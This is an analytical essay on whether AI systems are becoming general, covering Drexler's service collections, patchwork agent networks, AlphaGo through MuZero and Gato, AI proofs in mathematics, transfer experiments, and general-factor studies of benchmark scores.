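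On this view, a superhuman narrow result counts directly as progress toward general AI because it covers part of the space of tasks. Deep Blue therefore contributed, though it covered only a very small part. A system that combined Deep Blue, Chinook and Watson still couldn't learn a fourth skill. Drexler's answer is to include a service that develops new services, so his claim that the collection is general depends mainly on how good that service is.

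The AI industry has always been able to notice a missing skill and try to build it, though in the 1990s human engineers did that work. If we count the engineers as part of the system, the industry was arguably general long before its machines were impressive. The evidence that matters is therefore how much of this work machines can do without people, and how quickly.

Drexler's view also weakens the common objection that present models don't learn on the job. He points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly, and that the systems that learn don't have to be the ones that do the work. A language model that learns nothing on the job could therefore be part of a larger system that does learn, because its developer collects experience and trains the next version. But people still direct that process, and a system that improves only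 when a new version replaces the old one every few months does not seem to learn quickly.

Drexler was less successful at predicting how broad a single system could become. In 2019 he wrote that it was difficult even to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A month later OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, and within a few years individual models were translating, programming and answering questions about chemistry. Drexler has since acknowledged that he anticipated nothing like them, though he thinks his abstract model still fits. Their success makes a collection of narrow services look less necessary for general AI, though it doesn't show that such a collection couldn't be general.

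### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea for AI agents, programs that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not general individually but have complementary skills. They expect economics to favor this, since businesses won't pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared communication standards would let agents find and delegate tasks to one another. If connecting them remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to emerge.

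Their example is a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, C extracts figures such as revenue, D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. The group can produce the report even though none of its members could do so alone.

The example supports their case only if the agents are different. A single current model with a search engine and the ability to run code could do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the agents may be copies of one model, in which case much of the group's breadth comes from that model. Agent A also has the least narrow job, since it has to understand the request, divide it sensibly and combine the results.

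Tomašev and colleagues admit that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. They would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in enough different areas to count as general. The test is useful if researchers give the best single agent the same tools and as much computing time as the group. Researchers would also have to track what people contribute. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help could make the achievement trivial, but they would still recognize a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

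Schneider also expects the important systems to be collective. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she argues that savant systems and more capable ones will join people, cloud platforms and connected devices in planet-wide networks. She told Big Think that superintelligence will come from such networks, so she considers the fixation on AGI misplaced.

Connecting systems doesn't guarantee that they will work well together, and some researchers think coordination is the main thing missing. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a prediction about a test of causal reasoning. Leading models score at least 96% on a safety measure when the questions are about observed patterns, but only 20% to 75% when they are about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper predicts that larger models and more training in reasoning won't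 bring this gap within ten points without an external layer to check and keep track of the model's work. A model that narrowed the gap that far by itself would refute the prediction. If the prediction holds, it will be evidence that broad models need coordination, but not that coordination can make narrow models general.

### A chess engine and a chatbot

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that a system that handles thousands of unrelated requests achieves more goals in more environments than a chess engine does. Dhar and colleagues would say that it has a higher average, and Drexler that it covers more of the space of tasks. All three descriptions of its breadth are accurate, but they don't explain where the breadth comes from.

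The system might have separate skills and a switchboard that chooses among them, or its skills might draw on shared knowledge, so that what it learned for one task helps with others. Suppose somebody asks it to explain a chess position to a child in Portuguese verse. A switchboard could send the position to Deep Blue and the result to a program that writes verse, but Deep Blue supplies only a move and a score, so the second program would have no explanation to put into verse. To do this well, some part of the system has to combine knowledge of chess with knowledge of children.

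The amount of work needed to add each new skill would also help distinguish the two. In a pure bundle, the thousandth skill takes as much work as the first, unless it is an easier skill. If skills draw on shared knowledge, later ones should need fewer examples and less engineering. Large models with specialised subnetworks are probably somewhere in between.

There may well be no exact point at which narrow AI becomes general, just as no exact population makes a village a city. A chess engine is still very different from a system that can use what it has learned about one subject to learn another.

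## Whether the methods behind record results have become more general

Developers of record-setting AI systems have usually published what they supplied by hand and what the machine learned. This lets us check whether new skills have come to need less human work, and helps us judge how strongly each record supports claims of progress toward general AI. A chess win by a method that wasn't built for chess is stronger evidence of such progress than Deep Blue's win, because Deep Blue's developers filled it with chess knowledge.

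People use "general" for both algorithms and trained systems. An algorithm is general if people can apply it to many tasks, even if they have to train a new system from scratch for each one. A trained system is general if it can do many tasks with the same weights. A general algorithm can therefore produce systems that each do only one task.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go has roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it by hand, but DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. DeepMind used those games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead along moves to which the first network gave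 a high probability, and judged the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimates with the results of quick games played to the end.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. It still relied on a lot of human knowledge of the game. It learned from human games, and its designers also gave it features such as whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a common sequence for capturing stones.

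AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used none of the human games and almost none of the features. It began by playing almost at random. At each turn, a search using its single network found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

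Two months later, DeepMind applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and called it AlphaZero. It overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of training, but it used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go.

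AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what position a move would lead to. MuZero (2019) learned from experience to predict the effects of its actions. It turns its observations into an internal summary, then predicts how an action will change that summary, along with the reward, the likely winner and the best next move. The summary only has to contain what helps MuZero choose well, so MuZero never has to predict the board itself. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. MuZero is an early example of the learned world models that LeCun recommends.

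| System | What people supplied | What the system learned | What one trained network could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, search method, Go features, human games | Good moves, who is winning | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, search method, the board's symmetries | The same, from self-play | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules and a board encoding for each game, search method | The same | One game |
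| MuZero (2019) | Search method, possible actions, somewhere to practise, a score | Also what its actions lead to | One game |
| Gato (2022) | Demonstrations, mostly by specialist AI systems | To imitate them | About 600 tasks |

In the invented board-game example, a single win raised the probability that research is on a path to general AI from 50% to only 60%. Suppose instead that one algorithm masters 60 games with no built-in knowledge of how any of them works. Someone might give this result a probability of 0.5 if research is on that path and 0.2 otherwise. The ratio of 2.5 would raise the probability that research is on the path from 50% to about 71%.

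The games share two features that keep the 0.2 from being lower. A program can play them millions of times at little expense, and each game gives a clear score. The same method would be unacceptable for running a hospital if finding out which policies worked meant killing millions of patients.

### Gato

In May 2022, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that did 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and arm movements into one long sequence of numbers and trained the network to predict what came next, much as a language model predicts words. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

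Gato learned its 604 tasks by imitation. Most of its training data came from other AI systems, each of which had already learned its own task. So Gato might have learned 604 separate skills with little connecting them.

DeepMind tested this by leaving some tasks out of Gato's training and then teaching them to it with a few demonstrations. If Gato's skills drew on shared knowledge, it should have learned the new tasks faster than an untrained network. It did on some tasks, but the earlier training didn't help with the Atari game *Boxing*. DeepMind suspected that the game looked too different from everything else Gato had seen. On this evidence, Gato was somewhere between a bundle of separate skills and a system with shared knowledge.

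### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough for a sudden leap. Hanson expected progress to come from accumulating many tools and a lot of knowledge, with organisations borrowing from one another.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. Its architecture was simple, and it surpassed human players within days. It used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and was better as a result. DeepMind also hadn't needed to buy or borrow Go modules from other companies.

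Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools for superhuman performance on particular tasks. For example, computers can sort numbers faster than any person, using methods that take a few lines to write down. He thought that human-level AI would need a huge number of such tools, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Its simplicity was evidence of how complicated a Go player has to be, which is a separate question from how complicated a general intelligence has to be.

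Hanson had the better argument about AlphaGo Zero. Each of a thousand tasks could have a simple solution even if no single simple solution covered them all. Yudkowsky would have needed evidence that one tool covered a wide range of tasks, and a Go program couldn't provide that.

Language models later used a fairly uniform architecture, trained mostly to predict text, to handle tasks that people had expected to need separate tools. This fits Yudkowsky's view much better than Hanson's. But the models became broad by learning from enormous amounts of accumulated human knowledge, which Hanson had stressed and AlphaGo Zero had not used.

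### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful actions), drew a rule from this kind of history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that building researchers' own knowledge of a problem into a system helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the lesson was bitter because researchers would rather see their own ideas win.

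Sutton's examples mostly support his argument, though chess is a less clear case because Deep Blue combined enormous search with thousands of handmade features. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in reply that people were still supplying knowledge, but in different places. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus had made a similar point the year before about AlphaZero, which used a tree search that DeepMind designed rather than one learned from data.

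Both objections are right, but they would be stronger if the built-in parts were specific to each task. Tree search is useful in many games, and the assumption about cats also holds for dogs and tumours. Methods can rely on human design and still become more general if that design works for many tasks.

The machine-learning researcher Max Welling made the more serious objection that computing power helps only if there is enough data to learn from. In Go, a program can generate as many games as it likes. For a rare disease or a diplomatic crisis, there may be only a few examples, so a program has to rely more on prior knowledge. Sutton's history also comes from fields where data was plentiful or programs could easily practice, so it is weak evidence about fields with neither advantage.

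### From AlphaProof to the 2025 Olympiad

Researchers extended the research on game-playing programs to mathematics by turning proofs into something like a game. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A program can try one step after another, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete, much as the rules of Go determine who won.

AlphaProof, a specialised DeepMind system, learned to prove mathematical statements with the same kind of reinforcement learning as AlphaZero. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that DeepMind trained it on about 80 million mathematical statements converted into Lean. For a hard problem, it also generated millions of similar ones and practised on those.

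At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. That score was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, and a separate geometry program solved the fourth. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get four and a half hours for each set of three.

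The next year, DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general-purpose language model, to test a system that was not specialised for mathematics. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, finished within the time limit, and solved five of the six problems, earning a gold medal. OpenAI reported that one of its experimental language models had also solved five.

The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library from scratch. Deep Think could cite known results, as mathematicians do. In this case, the general system's wider knowledge gave it an advantage at the task the specialized system was built for.

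Specialised systems were still useful, however. A timeline on Lean's website lists a gold-medal performance at the same Olympiad by Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, and a silver by ByteDance's Seed Prover. Deep Think was a general model, but less general than its description suggests. Google had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems.

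Olympiad problems have known solutions that take a page or two. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, is much harder. When Epoch released the set in July 2025, the best models could solve only a few of the problems. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Astra also writes software and does office work, so its score is better evidence of generality than AlphaProof's medal. However, the set includes only problems whose answers a program can check.

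### The research proofs of 2026

Language models had started to solve previously unsolved problems. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had answered an open question by itself, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than he expected. The result had not yet been peer reviewed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, it came from the base model, which anybody could use.

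In August 2026, people at Anthropic asked a version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in trying, it improved a known result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians studied the work, and that Claude and another employee produced a version of it that a standard Lean tool accepted.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the months from May to November as the craziest in the history of mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old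 with a laptop and her own AI pipeline solved some smaller conjectures in November.

These announcements deserve very different amounts of confidence.

| Claim | How far others have confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI (September) | OpenAI wrote it in Lean, and mathematicians think it looks correct, but they have checked it less thoroughly than the Riemann proof |
| Navier–Stokes, a stronger result by Alpöge and Buckmaster (20 November) | A numerical certificate that the proof depends on was still missing at the announcement |
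| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude (20 November) | Outside mathematicians have checked both the proof and the statement by machine |
| VP differs from VNP, Anthropic and OpenAI separately (23 November) | Proofs in Lean, but in Anthropic's case only AI systems had judged whether the formal statement matched the conjecture |
| A quantum theory of gravity, a physicist with Astra (25 November) | Unverified, and physicists dispute it |

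For the September result, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of Lean, and UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* compares how far the checking has progressed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* covers the missing certificate, and VentureBeat covers the last two rows. VP and VNP are classes of algebraic calculation, and the conjecture that they differ is related to the P versus NP problem. Two companies' models produced proofs at almost the same time, which suggests that neither depended on a secret that only one company had.

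### What the checkers confirmed about the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function, called zeta, that has a close connection to prime numbers. It says that zeta is zero only at the negative even integers, where the zeros are easy to find, and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly ½. Among other things, this limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard estimate that goes back to Gauss gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to *x* is always less than

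√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

once *x* is above about 2,700. At one million this comes to about 550.

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read, so mathematicians ran it through Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

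The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland at MIT separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

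Even a flawless formal proof is worthless if it proves the wrong statement. Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the two teams had reported checking whether the formal statements matched the real problems. For the Riemann proof, the joint statement addresses this by certifying the formal statement as well as the proof. Two comparison tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched the definition already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had also described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof to fit to it.

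The checks also cover a more general version of the hypothesis, for similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the even broader versions mathematicians have proposed. A team has since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and that version has also passed independent checks.

The Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true, and Alpöge and Claude have proved it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to pay. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, and its president told the BBC that they came from "a pre-AI era".

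### How much people contributed

Alpöge chose the overall approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits it with several of the decisive steps. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that one of these was to use a chain of theta lifts (which carry information from one family of mathematical objects to another) whose length grows with the square root of a quantity in the argument. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

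This is more than help with the algebra. It is also less than a machine proving the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge is a professional number theorist, and his choice of approach may have saved Claude from thousands of bad ones. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, told AFP that the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool", as Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said in the same report that he doubted any human was about to find the proof. (On the same day, news came of a 900-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had drafted without AI. It still has gaps, but if he can fill them, Conrey's guess was wrong.)

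The account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. The checkers could confirm the proof but not how he and Claude found it.

Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains new concepts. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the new proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

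Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake and later came to admire. It's a good comparison, but it also shows why originality is poor evidence of generality, since the program that found Move 37 could only play Go.

The Riemann proof would be strong evidence of generality if it came from an ordinary general-purpose model. Alpöge used an unreleased internal version of Claude, and Anthropic has not said in detail how it trained that version. It may have been trained far more on writing Lean than the Claude models people use for everyday tasks. Claude is a family of models, so the version that proved the hypothesis and the version that wrote Mollick's economics paper may not be equally general.

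### What carries over from mathematics

Transfer occurs when training on some tasks makes a system better at tasks it was not trained on. If training in mathematics transfers to other tasks, a record in mathematics is also evidence about the model's ability at those tasks.

In 2025, Maggie Huan and her colleagues tested more than 20 language models that developers had trained to reason, mostly in mathematics. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks, and some had got worse at them. But the models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so the team also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, in two ways, using only a set of about 47,000 mathematics problems.

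In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions that a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the training reinforced those that reached the right answer. The team tested both versions on mathematics, other reasoning such as coding and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They measured transfer by dividing the percentage gain on other tasks by the percentage gain in mathematics. A model that went from 40 to 60 in mathematics (a 50% gain) and from 50 to 55 on other tasks (a 10% gain) would have a transfer of 20%.

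Both versions improved at mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, while the fine-tuned version got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and her colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning had. A plausible explanation is that training a model to copy somebody else's solutions changes more of what it already does, including things it does well, than training it on its own attempts.

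Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found a similar contrast the same year by changing the rules between training and testing. In a card game, a model had to combine four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used directions such as left and right.

| Score under the changed rules | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
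|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The fine-tuned navigation model had probably learned to answer in compass directions whatever the instructions were. It almost certainly still had its knowledge of how streets work. The gains from reinforcement learning are real but modest, and they were measured on the same task with one rule changed, which requires much less generalization than going from mathematics to wedding planning.

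In another 2025 experiment, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues studied transfer between subjects by training models with reinforcement learning on 92,000 problems in six areas. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved easily even when the training came from other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly improved only when the training included those tasks. The models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science before the experiment, so training in other areas seems to have helped them use what they already knew more than it taught them anything new.

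Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with correct rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points. When they gave out rewards at random, it rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. Models from other families gained little from random rewards. Huan's controlled experiment also used a Qwen model, so its result may not hold for every model.

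Robotics provides some evidence from outside text. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in many laboratories. In laboratories with little data of their own, a network trained on data from several kinds of robot succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had been using. In laboratories with plenty of data, the same network did no better than one trained on the local robot, but a much larger network did better. Learning from one robot did help with another, but all the robots were arms doing things like opening drawers.

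All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind the proofs of 2026. The results are good evidence that training on one subject sometimes helps with another, but they give no reason to expect that a model that has proved the Riemann hypothesis will be outstanding at everything else.

### Where answers can be checked

The usual objection to the record in mathematics is that it depends on automatic checking. A program can check whether a model's proof is valid, whether its code passes the tests or whether it won the game. Developers use these checks to reward good attempts during training and to discard bad ones afterwards.

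Discarding bad attempts makes a big difference. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and it tries 5,000 times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If the model's makers have a perfect checker, they can find the good attempt and announce a breakthrough. Otherwise, they have thousands of confident answers, nearly all wrong, and no easy way to choose among them. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that an AI that proposes solutions as code can be useful even if it is wrong eight times out of ten, because checking is easy.

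The November results fit the objection quite well. The Riemann proof had a checker and went from announcement to near-certainty in a day. The gravity paper, which a physicist worked on with Astra over about 400 million tokens of text, has no such checker, and physicists are still arguing about it. This doesn't show that Astra is worse at physics, because a correct theory of quantum gravity would also take a long time to check. Even if models were equally good at both subjects, we would hear about the successes in mathematics first.

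Automatic checking doesn't fully explain the record results. Lean can reject a bad proof, but a model still has to come up with a good one, and random guessing would take far too long on a hard theorem. Deep Think also wrote its Olympiad proofs in English, without a formal checker to test each step. Many jobs outside mathematics have partial checks too. For example, a program can check that a wedding's florist and caterer are coming on the same day, even though it can't tell whether the wedding was a success.

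Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The useful evidence would come from tasks like planning a wedding, which nobody can score automatically and which developers have not trained the models to do. If models that excel at proofs also improved sharply at such tasks, that would be evidence, of a kind more theorems could not provide, that the methods had become general.

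## Whether different abilities rise together

Researchers have given hundreds of language models the same tests, and models that do well in mathematics usually do well in law and medicine too. If a single underlying capacity produces all these scores, a record score in mathematics is also evidence of progress in law, medicine and perhaps practical tasks such as planning an event; otherwise, it is mostly evidence of progress in mathematics.

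### Spearman's general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. In 1904 he reported that someone who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones too. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, contributed to performance on all of them.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (in opposite directions). Researchers put the correlation for every pair of tests into a table called the correlation matrix. They then find the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If it captures a large share of that variation and all the weights are positive, the tests have a strong general factor.

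The calculation is simple when all *K* tests correlate equally, at some positive *r*. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance *K*. The first component then gives every test the same weight, and since the squares of the weights must add up to 1, each weight is 1/√*K*. The variance of the weighted sum is 1/*K* times the sum of all the entries in the matrix. *K* of those entries are 1 (each test with itself) and the other *K*(*K* − 1) are *r*, so the variance comes to 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. As a share of the total, that is

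(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

| Number of tests | Correlation between each pair | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 92.5% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 57% |
| 12 | 0.43 | 48% |
| 4 | 0 | 25% |

Four uncorrelated tests still give a share of 25%, and adding tests lowers the share even if the correlation stays the same. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore hard to compare. If the correlations are unequal, using their average in the formula gives a minimum, and the true share is somewhat higher.

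A general factor can arise without a single underlying capacity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. That is about the average correlation between human mental tests, although nothing in this example could be called "general intelligence".

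The factor also describes differences within a group, not the group's overall ability. A collection of models that could barely read would still have a strong general factor if the models that did better on one task also did better on all the others.

### Ilić and Gignac's 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated language models like people taking an intelligence test. For the version they published in 2024, they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac cut the sample to 591, partly by dropping models with similar names and the same number of weights.

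They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% for people. (The formula would give 75%, but they used a stricter method that set aside a smaller factor for reading and knowledge.)

Part of the difference is that models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which makes their scores less noisy. The tests were also narrow. All used text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. Narrowness can't explain the whole difference, since even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

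The sample of 591 models may also be less varied than its size suggests. Developers often make new models by adjusting existing ones, such as Meta's Llama, and the new models inherit most of their abilities as a set. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from larger samples, but those contained even more related models.

They declined to call the factor general intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to present unfamiliar problems, but a language model may have been trained on so much that its scores measure achievement, meaning what it has been taught. They took this possibility seriously but did not conclude that it was true, although Krakauer later described it as their conclusion. Achievement can also produce a general factor. For example, pupils at a school that teaches every subject well tend to get better marks in all of them.

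### Krakauer's rise and fall

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor had changed as models improved. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation.

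He then looked at each period separately, using four of those benchmarks:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor peaked when every company was following the same recipe of larger models and more data. He thinks it weakened once companies began to specialise and release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

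The fall to 64% is based on four models, and Krakauer calls his results from such small samples provisional. With so few models, scores often correlate by chance, so even unrelated tests would give a first component of about 60% on average. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, compares eight models with seven and could easily be due to chance too.

The correlations could also have fallen without the models becoming more specialised. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus some noise, and general ability accounts for 90% of the variance. Any two tests then correlate at 0.90. If later models differ only a third as much in general ability and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.50. Something like this happens when most new models score close to the maximum, as Krakauer notes they eventually do on every popular benchmark.

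Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He took this as a sign that improving one ability in a model weakens another. But the subtraction alone would produce about the same average. Because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −1/4.

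The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative. One was competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other was school arithmetic and writing short programs. Smaller groups of related abilities may well exist beneath the general factor, as they do in people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and fits them to the scores with a logistic curve:

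expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 140 should score 12%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Epoch uses models that have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one to put the two on the same scale. This is useful because a benchmark that could distinguish the models of 2023 is often too easy for those of 2026.

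The index's units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that two months later Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. Astra's own score had by then risen to 169, because Epoch re-estimates all the scores together as results come in. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that lets the index also give probabilities. Astra, for example, had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

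"More capable" here means higher on a scale that assumes a single dimension. The fitting procedure would give each model one number even if its abilities were unrelated, so the increase from 130 to 174 can't show that abilities rise together. The relevant evidence is that this number predicts scores on separate benchmarks well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for those in the same category.

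Abilities do not always rise together. Dhar and colleagues found that models' rankings on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, often differed from their rankings by people's preferences between their answers. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra still had the higher overall score, 166 to 164, so someone choosing a model for programming by overall score would have picked the weaker one.

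### "Claudiness"

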